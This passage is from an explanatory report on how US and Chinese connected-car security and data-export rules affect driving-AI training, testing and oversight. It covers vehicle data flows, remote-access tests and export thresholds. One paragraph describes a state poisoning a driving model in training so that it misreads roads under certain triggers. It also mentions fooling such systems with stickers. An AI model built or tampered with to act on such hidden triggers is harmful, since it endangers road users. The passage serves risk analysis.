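# How national data and connected-technology restrictions fragment AI development and oversight: the case of connected cars

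## Connected cars, driving AI and what fragmentation means

A connected vehicle is a car that exchanges data with outside networks, for example by cellular, satellite or Wi-Fi. Over 90% of new vehicles in the United States collect and transmit telematics (data on their trips and operation), according to *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025). Carmakers use the connection for navigation, remote diagnosis and over-the-air updates (new software sent to the car remotely). Companies that develop driving software also use it to collect the data that trains their AI models to drive.

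Governments now treat the link as a security matter too. China restricts which driving data, algorithms and vehicle code may leave the country. The United States bars connected-car software and hardware with Chinese or Russian ties, and limits Chinese access to bulk data about Americans. Officials in both countries worry about spying and about someone taking control of cars remotely. But driving AI depends on moving data and software, often between countries, and safety authorities may need to examine a system built abroad. How far the security rules fragment this development and oversight is an empirical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what cars record and how driving models are trained.

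### What a car records and what its maker receives

Much of the data connected cars collect is mundane. The Markup's *Who Is Collecting Data from Your Car* (2022) lists whether a door is unlocked, whether a passenger is in a seat, the cabin temperature, where a trip starts, speed, braking and the song on the stereo. The car's computers process this data and send it over a cellular connection to the manufacturer's servers.

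Driving features need sensors that face outward. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) by the American robotaxi company Waymo. Many cars carry only some of these sensors. *Smartphones on wheels*, by the Warsaw think tank OSW, notes that there may also be cameras, infrared sensors, fingerprint scanners and microphones inside the cabin. It adds that Chinese regulators also worry about what someone could infer from millions of cars at once, such as the volume of traffic around military units.

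A car records far more than it sends. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* states that its cars process outside video on board by default and do not record continuously. The cars can send Tesla two kinds of video clip, each at most 30 seconds long. They send one kind after a serious event such as a collision, with the vehicle's identification number and possibly the time and place attached. They send the other kind, which is used to train driving software, only if the owner has agreed to share data. However, the cars may generate telemetry and logs continuously, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*. These documents are Tesla's own account of its practice and cannot show what actually leaves a car. Other makers may send more or less.

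### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual scale for driving software has six levels and comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human constantly supervises. The human must be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. "Driver assistance" here means Level 2, although SAE uses that name for Level 1. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does the whole driving task without constant supervision.

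A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on what the human does, so someone responsible for driving is still the driver even if they ignore the road. Lawmakers also distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. The US connected-vehicle rule covers software for automated driving systems, but its drafters dropped driver assistance from an earlier list of systems they considered covering.

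### How a fleet improves a driving model

Modern driving software consists largely of neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has a model's weights can run or copy it without the footage used to train it.

Developers improve these models in a repeating cycle. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) presents an open-source version that covers data acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. Company systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same order.

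Collection often starts from a known weakness. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent filed in 2019, takes the case of a model that handles tunnel exits badly. Engineers assemble a small set of images with and without tunnel exits, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, and train a small classifier on them. The classifier takes its input from an intermediate layer of the network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing. Tesla sends it to the fleet over the air without touching the core driving software. Each car then scores what its cameras see. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the image along with details such as location, road type, speed and steering angle. So a small program goes out, and images, positions and logs come back. If the engineers and their servers sit in another country, both cross a border. (A patent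 proves that someone worked out a design; it does not prove that Tesla's cars use it today.)

Selection matters because nobody could use everything. Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours, according to the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, whom Teslarati quotes. That figure measures driving, though, and the uploaded clips are a much smaller quantity. To decide which scenes deserve attention, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, propose a score for the value of a scene *s*:

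$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s\mid\theta) + w_d D(s\mid \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$$

*R* measures how dangerous the scene is. *U* measures how unsure the current model, with weights θ, is about it. *D* measures how far the scene lies from the existing training data, and the three *w* terms set how much each measure counts. The paper does not discuss how this formula affects cross-border work. Calculating *U* requires running the current model on the scene, and calculating *D* requires comparing the scene with the existing training set. A team that wants to choose footage inside one country therefore needs the weights there, plus the training data or some summary of it. Otherwise the candidate footage has to leave the country. The team also has to repeat the selection as the model changes, because a scene loses value when the model learns to handle it.

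Next, people or software label the chosen scenes, marking objects, paths and good or bad decisions. Human labels are more accurate than automatic ones but cost more, so Xu and colleagues would reserve people for rare and dangerous scenes. The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi combines the two methods in *DriveFoundry* (2026). A model that handles both images and text helps label the scenes, and experts correct the labels. Labelling requires staff who can see the footage. They could view it from abroad through a remote login, but China's 2026 export guidelines count such access as an export even if the data stay on a server in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*.

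Training combines the labelled data, the current weights and a great deal of computing power, normally in a data centre. The largest models are too big to run in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" models and then distilling them, which means training "student" models, small enough for the car, to reproduce what the teachers do. In each round of training, Xiaomi's developers combine new corrections with a sample of earlier records, which helps the model keep skills it already has. A company that sends its weights to a second country without the footage behind them can therefore continue training on data from local roads, but it cannot retrain on the old footage there.

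Developers test a new version of the model in simulation before it drives on a road. When they replay a recorded trip, the other cars don't react to what the model does, so Waymo uses simulations in which surrounding traffic reacts. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in simulated trips and in logs from the road. This step requires the model's weights, scenes built from past driving, and a lot of computing. It doesn't require a road, so a company can do it anywhere it can legally bring the data and the weights together.

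Developers have to test a car on the roads where it will later drive, with engineers at hand, so they send the model weights to the test site and get the logs back. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles without a human driver. Waymo benefits from this argument because it has more than 200 million such miles, but any developer shut out of a country's roads still cannot finish testing there.

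Finally, the maker sends the approved version to its cars over the air. A copy of the onboard weights is then in every country where the cars drive, even if the larger teacher model and all the training data stay in one data centre. The cars send back new logs, and the cycle begins again.

### Two kinds of restriction

A data-export limit restricts which data may be sent abroad or accessed by people there. Under the Chinese guidelines, a company must pass an export security assessment by the cyberspace regulator before it exports "important data", the legal category for data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. The requirement applies regardless of the company's nationality, so a Chinese carmaker filming streets in Shanghai needs this approval just as a German one does.

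A supplier-origin ban excludes a product because of who made it or controls its maker. The US rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) sets out, applies to suppliers "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia. It covers their automated-driving software and their vehicle connectivity systems, the parts and software that link a car to outside networks. Officials said the Chinese and Russian governments could compel such companies to help them extract data or manipulate cars remotely. Passing a security test does not lift the ban, though a company can apply for a specific authorisation. One argument for this is that a test covers only the software in the car today, while officials are also worried about what the supplier might send later.

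Data-export limits and supplier-origin bans interrupt the training cycle at different points. An export limit restricts the transfer of data from cars to data centres abroad, and a company can often respond by labelling the data and training inside the country. A supplier-origin ban blocks the sale of the system. It would still apply if a Chinese-owned developer trained an automated driving system in Ohio, on American footage, with American staff.

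### Three senses of fragmentation

"Fragmentation" can refer to data, to models or to oversight, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

Fragmentation of data means that developers cannot pool driving data from different jurisdictions. One sign of it would be a carmaker keeping its Chinese footage out of its worldwide training set because it could not get export approval. Developers training or testing on data from other jurisdictions would be evidence against it. Xiaomi's team did this when it evaluated its model on PhysicalAI, an open dataset from the American chipmaker Nvidia, which Xu and colleagues list at 310,895 clips of "global" origin. The team also compared its model with Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models. The version of Xiaomi's model with 9 billion weights predicted paths more accurately than every other model tested on the dataset. In simulation it had fewer close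 encounters and left the road less often than the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, but made less progress and got a lower overall score. A Chinese carmaker is therefore using data and models from an American company, but this does not show whether Xiaomi could send footage from its own Chinese customers out of China.

Fragmentation of models means separate weights or code for each jurisdiction. An example would be a company that sells the same car in two countries but maintains a second driving model for one of them because a rule bars the first. A single release running in both countries would be evidence against fragmentation, even if its settings differed. Tesla's notice describes cars that detect which country they are in and adapt features such as speed-limit warnings, which software can do without a second model. Data can be fragmented even when models are not. A company might train on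 footage that must stay in China and then, if the law allows, export only the resulting weights.

Fragmentation hampers oversight because inspectors see only part of a system. A crash investigator might ask for training records or model weights, and the maker might answer that another country's law forbids handing them over. It would count against this claim if an authority obtained logs or test evidence from abroad and used them in its own safety audit (an inspection by someone other than the developer). A refusal isn't always due to national restrictions, because companies have their own reasons for withholding information. Tesla, for example, reserves the right in its data disclosure to impose access controls and confidentiality agreements where trade secrets are involved. This is a commercial barrier, which an inspector may face even within one country.

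The same caution applies to the other two senses of fragmentation. Countries differ in their road rules, signs and driving habits, and some drive on the left. Xu and colleagues say real-world data capture region-specific habits, so a company completely free to move data might still want local footage and a locally adjusted model. Public datasets were already limited to particular countries before the current rules existed. The survey lists a German one from 2020 and another from 2021 that combines data from the United States and Singapore. Companies within a single country also withhold data from their rivals.

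A company could have a separate Chinese model because of regulation or because of Chinese traffic, so the model's existence alone doesn't show that a restriction caused the split. The ideal test would remove the restriction while keeping the roads and the competitors the same. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it by following a single company's data and software before and after a rule takes effect. They can also compare the company's practice across a restricted border with its practice across an open one where the roads differ about as much.

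### Timeline

- 2017: China's Cybersecurity Law.
- 2021: China's Data Security Law. Together with the Cybersecurity Law it requires carmakers to store key data inside the country, as OSW explains.
- 17 March 2025: the US connected-vehicle rule takes effect.
- 3 February 2026: the Chinese government publishes its guidelines on exporting automotive data.
- Model year 2027: the US prohibition on software begins to apply. Carmakers commonly start selling a model year during the calendar year before it.
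- Model year 2030: the US prohibition on connectivity hardware follows, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*.

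## What security tests and incidents show about the risk

The security case for keeping foreign suppliers out of connected cars rests on four premises:

1. Cars gather sensitive data.
2. The supplier can reach the car remotely after selling it.
3. A government can compel the supplier to use that access or hand over the data.
4. Excluding the supplier works better than technical safeguards.

American legislators argue for the first three in almost these terms. An announcement from the office of Rep. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican sponsoring a bill to ban Chinese cars, cites the location and personal data that the cars transmit, the possibility of controlling some of them remotely, and Chinese law that forces carmakers to cooperate with the security services. But a government could accept all of this and still cut the cars' outside connections rather than ban the cars.

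Most of the public evidence comes from security tests, which can prove that something is possible. Only incidents can prove that someone has done it, and there are far fewer incidents than tests.

### What cars collect and where it goes

Hardly anyone disputes that cars record sensitive data. Miller (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, told a US congressional commission that even a location log alone is useful to a spy, because the place someone drives to every morning is probably where they work. There is more doubt about where the data go.

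The most commonly cited evidence comes from one car. Tor Indstøy, a risk manager at the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, bought a Chinese NIO ES8, and a team of about ten experts collected data from it for two and a half years. Indstøy and Tjomsland report in *Lion Cage* that the car exchanged data constantly, even when it appeared to be off, and that 90% of the data packets went to China. OSW and Miller both repeat this figure as a warning, but a packet may hold a piece of video or just a request for the time. The destinations on the team's list include several servers that computers use to set their clocks. About 70% of the packets were encrypted, so the team could not read most of the traffic. The study shows that this car was in steady contact with servers in China, but not how much of the data it sent was sensitive. At least some of it was, since the driver's voice commands left the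 car, according to Miller.

Moolenaar, who also chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a stronger claim in December 2026, when he said the committee "has documented how China-made vehicles are also rolling data collection devices", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). He named no vehicle, test or incident in that statement, and the description would fit almost any new car. At a hearing a year earlier he had called modern vehicles "potential spy platforms with a kill switch inside", as reported in Gulf News' *China’s ‘spy cars’ alarm US lawmakers over automotive, national security threats*. The public evidence supports only the claim that vehicles could be used for spying.

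Carmakers also leak data without any government's involvement. In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that the Volkswagen group had left location data from its cars exposed. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments, cites this leak and a 2023 one at Toyota as evidence of how detailed carmakers' records are. The Toyota leak came from badly configured cloud storage. The leaks at these two non-Chinese companies support the premise that cars gather sensitive data, but they also weaken the case for exclusion, because an intelligence service may be able to get the data without the carmaker's help.

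### Who can reach a car from outside

In 2015 two security researchers took over a Jeep remotely and could affect its steering and brakes without having modified or touched the car. Their paper led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. That flaw is no longer current, but researchers have since found others. In 2016 Keen Security Lab, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, remotely gained control of driving functions in a Tesla. In 2024 a researcher showed that anyone who knew a Kia's licence plate number could locate the car, unlock it and start its engine through the company's web systems.

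All of these attackers were outsiders exploiting mistakes that the manufacturers wanted to fix. A supplier acting on a government's orders would already have authorised access, so it would not need a mistake to exploit, and it would not want to close its route into the car. The Jeep case proves that a route can exist from the mobile network to the brakes, but it is only indirect evidence about what suppliers can do.

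Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a direct test of supplier access in Norway in 2025. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, had two buses examined inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The testers wanted to know whether the manufacturer could stop the bus and whether the bus's cameras could be used as part of a surveillance network.

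The Yutong bus can receive software over the air, while the VDL bus cannot and its critical systems are isolated. Yutong can access the system that controls its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter also reported that the buses' cameras are not connected to the internet, but according to the testers, Indstøy and Tjomsland, this was true only of the outward-facing cameras. The cameras inside both buses were online to a partner company in Sweden.

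Later accounts have exaggerated the result. Miller writes of an "unlimited ability" to update the battery software and of data going back to servers in China. Yutong says it stores the data in Germany and uses it only for maintenance and improvement, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The Danish transport company Movia, which is reviewing its own buses, told the Associated Press that the tests showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control. This is consistent with Ruter's finding if "control" means driving the bus, since the bus can be stopped remotely but not driven remotely.

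The comparison between the buses is also weaker than it looks. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German trade publication Nahverkehrspraxis, objects that the two vehicles were not comparable. I think this is right, because the test design left too many differences between them.

The buses differed not only in country of origin but also in age and in whether they accept over-the-air updates, and the updates alone explain the result. A new European bus with remote updates would have been a more informative comparison. Movia also relayed the testers' remark that the problem affects all vehicles with such electronics. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that many carmakers openly sell remote immobilisation as protection against theft. The Norwegian test is therefore good evidence that a supplier can access its vehicles remotely, but it does not show that Chinese suppliers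 can do so more easily than others.

### Whether a government has used this access

The evidence that China can compel carmakers to cooperate comes mostly from its laws. Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, Chinese carmakers could in principle have to support intelligence work, possibly by handing over data they hold abroad, according to OSW. The law is not evidence that China has made such demands. American legislators treated that as an open question in May 2025, when they asked the Chinese carmaker BYD whether any Chinese agency had requested access to US data, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Probe PRC-Affiliated Transportation Manufacturers for Potential National Security Threats* (2025).

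There appears to be no public case of a state using a carmaker's access to spy on cars or disable them abroad. People who would have good reason to cite one cite something else:

- Miller describes Russian hackers targeting 10,000 connected cameras at Ukraine's borders to track aid shipments, and media reports that Israel hacked Iranian traffic cameras. Both show how much intelligence services value street footage, but in both the state broke in and did not go through a manufacturer.
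- OSW mentions British press reports from 2023 of a suspected Chinese tracking device in a government vehicle. The reports concern a suspicion, and a planted device would not show that a carmaker had misused its ordinary access.
- The NIS Cooperation Group points to a manufacturer that remotely disabled stolen tractors during the war in Ukraine in 2022. This is proof of use, but by a company against thieves, and the group mentions no government order.

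The lack of a known case is weaker evidence against spying than against sabotage. A connected car sends data to its maker all day, and the traffic would not reveal whether the maker later gave a copy to an intelligence service. Owners would notice if thousands of cars stopped, so it is fairly safe to conclude that this has not happened. That is little guide to what would happen in a future war, though, because a government able to stop cars this way would probably save that ability for one. The NIS Cooperation Group calls coerced sabotage "not highly likely" but potentially devastating.

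One of the group's 14 top risks is an attack on the driving AI itself. A hostile state could tamper with a model during training so that it misreads the road in certain situations or when given a certain command. Nobody has recorded an attack on a car's onboard AI, although researchers have fooled such systems with stickers and projected images. The group says such an attack would be hard to prove or trace.

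### China's case against foreign cars

Chinese officials make the same argument about foreign cars. In 2023 the Standardization Administration of China warned that vehicles from foreign makers had brought "potential and incalculable security risks", in OSW's translation. The agency treats the images and laser scans that cars record as surveying, which Chinese law restricts, and alleges that geographic data is already being illegally collected and transferred abroad. It names no company or incident in this passage, so the warning is weak evidence for the same reason as Moolenaar's statement.

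In 2021 Beijing restricted the use of Teslas by military personnel and government agency employees, according to Miller. Informal limits also kept Teslas away from some government buildings, military facilities, airports and motorways, and from places where Xi Jinping was due to appear. In 2023 a notice in the car park at Yueyang airport read "Confidential controlled area. Teslas may not enter", according to OSW. Airport police explained that Teslas can film their surroundings after the owner leaves. They objected to what the cars could record, not to anything Tesla was known to have done with the footage. Poland and Israel have since barred Chinese cars from military sites on similar grounds.

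Tesla opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store its Chinese data locally, but the restrictions stayed in place. In April 2024 its Model 3 and Model Y passed a data-security certification, and the authorities relaxed the restrictions. To pass the current version of the tests, a car must detect at least 90% of the faces and licence plates it films so that it can anonymise them, and it must not collect personal data in the cabin unless the driver switches this on. China thus let a foreign supplier address a security concern by passing a test, which the US rule does not allow. But the certification covers only data handling, not whether Tesla could disable a car remotely.

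### Whether exclusion works better than safeguards

No one has tested how exclusion compares with technical safeguards, but it is possible to ask how well each safeguard would work against a supplier acting under orders.

Local storage would do little to protect data if the supplier kept access to it. A Chinese company could open files stored in Germany from Beijing, and the NIS Cooperation Group considers it impossible to guarantee that a supplier subject to far-reaching intelligence laws will not hand over European data. A government could require a domestic company to hold the data and lock the supplier out, but the supplier could then no longer use the footage to train its driving models. Processing data inside the car works better for some sensors. Miller rates the risk from cabin cameras and microphones as low if the car processes their data locally and deletes it quickly. Outward-facing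 cameras are harder to deal with because developers want to keep the footage for training. None of these measures prevents sabotage.

Inspecting code does not cover updates the supplier sends later. EU rules require secure update systems, but the manufacturer itself verifies what an update contains, so the NIS Cooperation Group concludes that the rules do not adequately cover deliberately malicious updates. As a partial solution, Ruter is introducing a delay on signals to its Yutong buses so that it can examine updates before they arrive. This is more promising for a battery controller than for a driving model, because nobody can simply read through a model's weights.

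Blocking remote access is the best-supported measure. Removing the Yutong bus's SIM card immediately cuts its connection, according to Bus-News' *Ruter Examines Cybersecurity Risks in Chinese Electric Buses*. Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses, is also responding to the proven remote-access capability by developing firewalls and tightening its requirements for future purchases, but it has not banned the buses. The Norwegian government has been more cautious. Its transport minister said he wanted to assess the risks of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, Energy Daily reported.

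Ruter's solution may not last. It works because the bus is simple, with a single connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect that as driver assistance and automation advance, cameras and controls will become too integrated to isolate. Cutting the connection also blocks security fixes and the upload of training data, a trade-off that most car owners, unlike a bus company with engineers, can't manage.

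Carmakers and security analysts disagree about whether existing rules are sufficient. BMW Group (2026), which would have to comply with any new rules, argues that the UN cybersecurity regulation for vehicles already requires manufacturers to manage supplier risk. Weber and Pericàs Riera argue in *Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity* that EU rules remain too technical and should treat non-technical risk factors as a core principle. The NIS Cooperation Group agrees with them and recommends that EU countries have the power to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, because fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation may not restrain a company whose government can coerce it.

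The best argument for exclusion is that it removes the need to trust a supplier's future updates. However, it would not have stopped the Jeep takeover or the Volkswagen leak, and its effectiveness depends on how well a carmaker knows its own software. Different vendors write the code for different components, and Miller finds that carmakers often know surprisingly little about their supply chains. One car executive has said publicly that his company finds it "challenging" to make sure its data do not reach China.

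## What Chinese law lets out of the country

China has responded to concerns about what cars film mainly by controlling the data, regardless of who built the car. Chinese law does not ban the export of driving data, but footage that counts as important data needs an export security assessment. Since February 2026, whether footage counts as important data has depended partly on numerical criteria.

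### The layers of rules

The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to classify their data and gives special protection to "important data". A company that holds important data must put someone in charge of them and submit risk assessments to the authorities, even if the data never leave China. The law does not specify which car data are important.

Five government bodies drew up a first list in 2021 as part of a set of trial provisions. *智能汽車收集個人信息的邊界與規制* (朱, 2021) describes these provisions as combining China's data-security laws with its laws on personal information. The list covered data about military zones and government offices, traffic and freight flows that reflect economic activity, the operation of charging networks, exterior footage showing faces or licence plates, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Most categories had no numerical threshold. According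 to *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, companies struggled to export even data with little bearing on national security because it fell into one of the broad categories.

Surveying law requires separate approvals. In principle, only organisations with a surveying qualification may collect and process mapping data, and they normally do so inside China. Images, coordinates and point clouds (sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce) can all count as mapping data. To send such data abroad, a company must get approval to provide them to foreigners or pass a map review before it can apply for an export security assessment. It must also treat files containing coordinates with state-approved technology that keeps sensitive geography confidential. Few exports have followed this route, according to 段 and colleagues.

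Eight ministries signed the newest guidelines on 30 January 2026 and published them on 3 February. The guidelines define which of car companies' data are important, using 27 categories that contain 51 kinds of data, but do not create a new export procedure. The industry ministry plans to revise the tests for important data as the technology develops, according to its answers in 中国电子报's *着力提升汽车数据出境便利化水平* (2026).

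### The routes out

Depending on the data, a company may have to pass an export security assessment, sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtain certification. Some exports require none of these. The thresholds below come from Geopolitechs' translation. The counts of people restart every 1 January.

| What the company sends abroad | What it must do first |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any quantity | Pass a security assessment |
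| Personal information on 1 million people or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the company operates critical information infrastructure | Pass a security assessment |
| Personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Sign a standard contract or obtain certification |
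| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Sign a standard contract or obtain certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | Nothing |

A company that needs a security assessment first examines the risks itself and then applies to the cyberspace regulator, normally through its Chinese subsidiary. It has to describe the type and volume of the data but does not have to hand over the data, according to the ministry. It may not split a large export into small ones to avoid the assessment. It has to apply again if a change in circumstances affects the security of the data. The June 2025 draft guidelines, 交通运输部's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), give examples such as a change in the purpose of the export or the type of data. Developers of driving AI could therefore have to reapply repeatedly, because engineers keep asking for new kinds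 of scene as the model improves.

The guidelines also list nine exemptions, three of which are new and concern security vulnerabilities, security incidents and recalls. The exemption most useful for training covers foreign data. A company may bring European footage to China, process it there and send it out again without any procedure, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. Chinese law therefore makes it much easier for a global carmaker to pool the rest of the world's footage in China than to add Chinese footage to a pool elsewhere.

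English summaries of these rules disagree on some important points. Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines* lists an exemption for key suppliers that provide non-personal information for research and development. That would let a driving-software company export its code freely, but the exemption appears in neither the translated guidelines nor the 2025 draft. The summary also gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date, but the official notice sets no such date, and the lawyers Zhao, Sima and Xu write that the guidelines came into force immediately. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) says the three new exemptions do not apply to important data, whereas the ministry says they exempt important data from the assessment.

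### Access from abroad

Remote access counts as export whenever people or organisations outside China can view, retrieve or download data stored in the country. The data are stored inside China according to both the 2025 draft and JETRO's *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), an analysis from Japan's trade-promotion agency. Huld, in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, instead describes the data as "stored overseas", which would leave out remote logins to Chinese servers.

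If a carmaker stores footage in a data centre in Shanghai and the footage counts as important data, the company therefore needs a security assessment before its engineers in Munich can view it remotely. The definition refers to people outside the territory, so the engineers' location seems to matter, not their nationality. They could fly to Shanghai and view the footage there, if the surveying rules allow it.

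The rule also affects routine maintenance. 段 and colleagues give the example of a foreign headquarters that maintains its Chinese vehicle platform remotely. If its staff view the platform's configuration or a map of its internal network, they may be exporting important data, at least if the platform serves a million cars or more. Suppliers face the same tests when they send data to a foreign parent company or research centre.

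Companies have to keep evidence of the data they export. Systems that send automotive data directly abroad must retain all the traffic for a week and samples of it for at least a month, in a form that lets inspectors read the contents. Companies must keep the logs for at least three years.

The definition leaves some room for remote work because it covers only "automotive data", meaning personal information and important data. A single accuracy score for a driving model would normally be neither. A team abroad could therefore send code to China, have local staff run it on local footage and get the score back, but it could not watch the clips in which the model failed.

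### When a training set becomes important data

According to JETRO's table of the final tests, a dataset for training driver assistance or automated driving is important data if it meets any one of these conditions:

- A national major project or national key research programme supported it.
- It relates to work on connected-car security or driving automation that won an award at provincial or ministerial level or higher.
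- It involves military zones, defence-industry sites, or Party or government offices at county level or above, or someone could deduce such places from it.
- Someone could derive classified or sensitive geographic information by combining and analysing it.
- It covers at least 30 days in total of traffic, pedestrian or freight flows that reflect the economy of a prefecture-level city or larger area.
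- It shows or reveals police work at accidents, security at large events or other public-security enforcement.
- It includes data collected from 100,000 or more vehicles operating in China.
- It involves 2,000 hours or more of original footage of real surroundings, or someone generated it from such footage.
- It involves 10 million or more original images, or someone generated it from such images.

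The condition about sensitive places applies to any amount of data. County-level government offices are in ordinary towns, so a short clip of an unremarkable street could meet it. A developer would have to remove such scenes before the numerical limits became relevant.

The same tests also apply to features extracted from images and laser scans. The 2025 draft's examples of such features include road markings, vehicles, pedestrians, and the position and shape of an object. The final version adds the words "generated from", which would cover a simulated street that engineers reconstructed from real footage. It is less clear whether they would cover a wholly invented street produced by a model that had only trained on such footage.

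Logs of steering, braking and acceleration are easier to export on their own, because they face these tests only after a company has linked them to exterior footage or radar data. Linked logs are subject to the limit of 100,000 vehicles, but not to the 2,000-hour or 10-million-image limits. But a model that learns to drive from cameras needs to know what the driver did in response to each scene, so separating the logs from the footage removes much of their value.

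Raw exterior footage and test scenes also become important data if they contain a real face whose bounding box is at least 32 pixels on its shortest side, or a real licence plate of at least 16 pixels. 段 and colleagues point out that a national standard calls for anonymisation at these sizes. Blurring the faces and plates resolves this, but the limits on hours, images and vehicles still apply.

### How quickly a developer reaches the limits

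Suppose a test car has eight cameras that each record 30 frames a second, the developer keeps every frame, and every frame counts as an original image. The car then reaches the image limit in less than two working days:

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{8 \times 30} \approx 41{,}667 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ hours}$$

If 50 such cars each drive eight hours a day, they log 400 driving hours a day and reach the 2,000-hour limit in five days. If the authorities counted each camera's footage separately, one hour with all 50 cars on the road would count as 400 hours, and the cars would reach the limit in five hours.

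| Limit and way of counting | Driving time for one car | Driving time per car for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million images, counting every frame | 11.6 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10 million images, keeping one frame per camera per second | 347 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 2,000 hours, counting driving time | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |
| 2,000 hours, counting each camera separately | 250 hours | 5 hours |

The tests do not specify which way to count. Counting every video frame as an image would make the limit on hours almost pointless, because 2,000 hours of video from a single camera at 30 frames a second contain 216 million frames. The drafters more likely meant the image limit to apply to still pictures and the limit on hours to apply to video. If so, the five-day figure is a better guide than the 11.6-hour figure for a company that exports video.

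A customer fleet can reach the same 2,000-hour limit with short clips. The maximum clip length in Tesla's privacy notice is 30 seconds, and 240,000 clips of that length add up to 2,000 hours. A carmaker with 80,000 cars in China would be below the limit on vehicles but would reach the limit on hours once each car had sent three 30-second clips.

The limits on hours and images have no stated period, unlike the counts of people, which restart each January. A company that exports 500 hours a year might therefore reach the limit in its fourth year. It would be risky to assume that these limits also restart each year, because the guidelines forbid splitting data to avoid an assessment.

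A company could still export a small sample of images if they showed nothing sensitive and the surveying rules permitted it. Tesla's patent, for example, describes training a tunnel-exit detector on a hundred or a thousand images, which is far below the limits. The large collections that such a detector would then gather from the fleet would exceed them.

### Algorithms, code and weights

The guidelines set separate tests for a company that wants to export a trained model but not the footage. Algorithm files, source code and parameters are important data if they meet any one of three conditions:

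- A national major project or national key research programme supported them.
- They relate to work on connected-car security or driving automation that won an award at provincial or ministerial level or higher.
- They could affect national scientific and technological security, industry competitiveness or the like.

The 2025 draft defines the parameters as the model's training parameters and weight coefficients, so model weights fall under these tests. It covers source code only if the code is AI-based and the developer has not released it as open source.

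None of the three conditions refers to how much footage the model was trained on. A model trained on a million hours of Chinese driving that met none of them could probably leave the country without an assessment. The exception would be if weights count as "generated from" footage, since anyone who trains on 2,000 hours of it would then have produced important data. The drafters probably did not intend this, because the phrase appears in the tests for datasets, features, test scenes and exterior footage but not in the test for parameters.

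The competitiveness condition makes this hard to rely on. Companies have no list of technologies or numerical measure to check, so 段 and colleagues advise those with core or leading technology to prepare their own justification or consult the regulator. A foreign carmaker with an average driving model could plausibly argue that exporting it would not harm Chinese industry, but a leading Chinese developer would find that harder to argue. Before the guidelines, a company could in principle export technology that was not on China's export-control lists, but some of that technology may now need a security assessment.

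An exception covers algorithms that are preinstalled in a car and cannot be extracted for use elsewhere. The 2025 draft lacked this exception, so a Chinese carmaker might have needed a security assessment to sell abroad any car whose driving software met one of the conditions. It is unclear how well the maker must protect the weights to qualify, or whether the exception covers new weights that a server in China later sends over the air to a car in Europe.

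### Free-trade zones and approvals

Some free-trade zones have a negative list, which names the data that still need an assessment, contract or certification before export. Companies registered in the zone may export all other data without any of these. Beijing, Tianjin, Chongqing and Fujian have published negative lists that cover cars.

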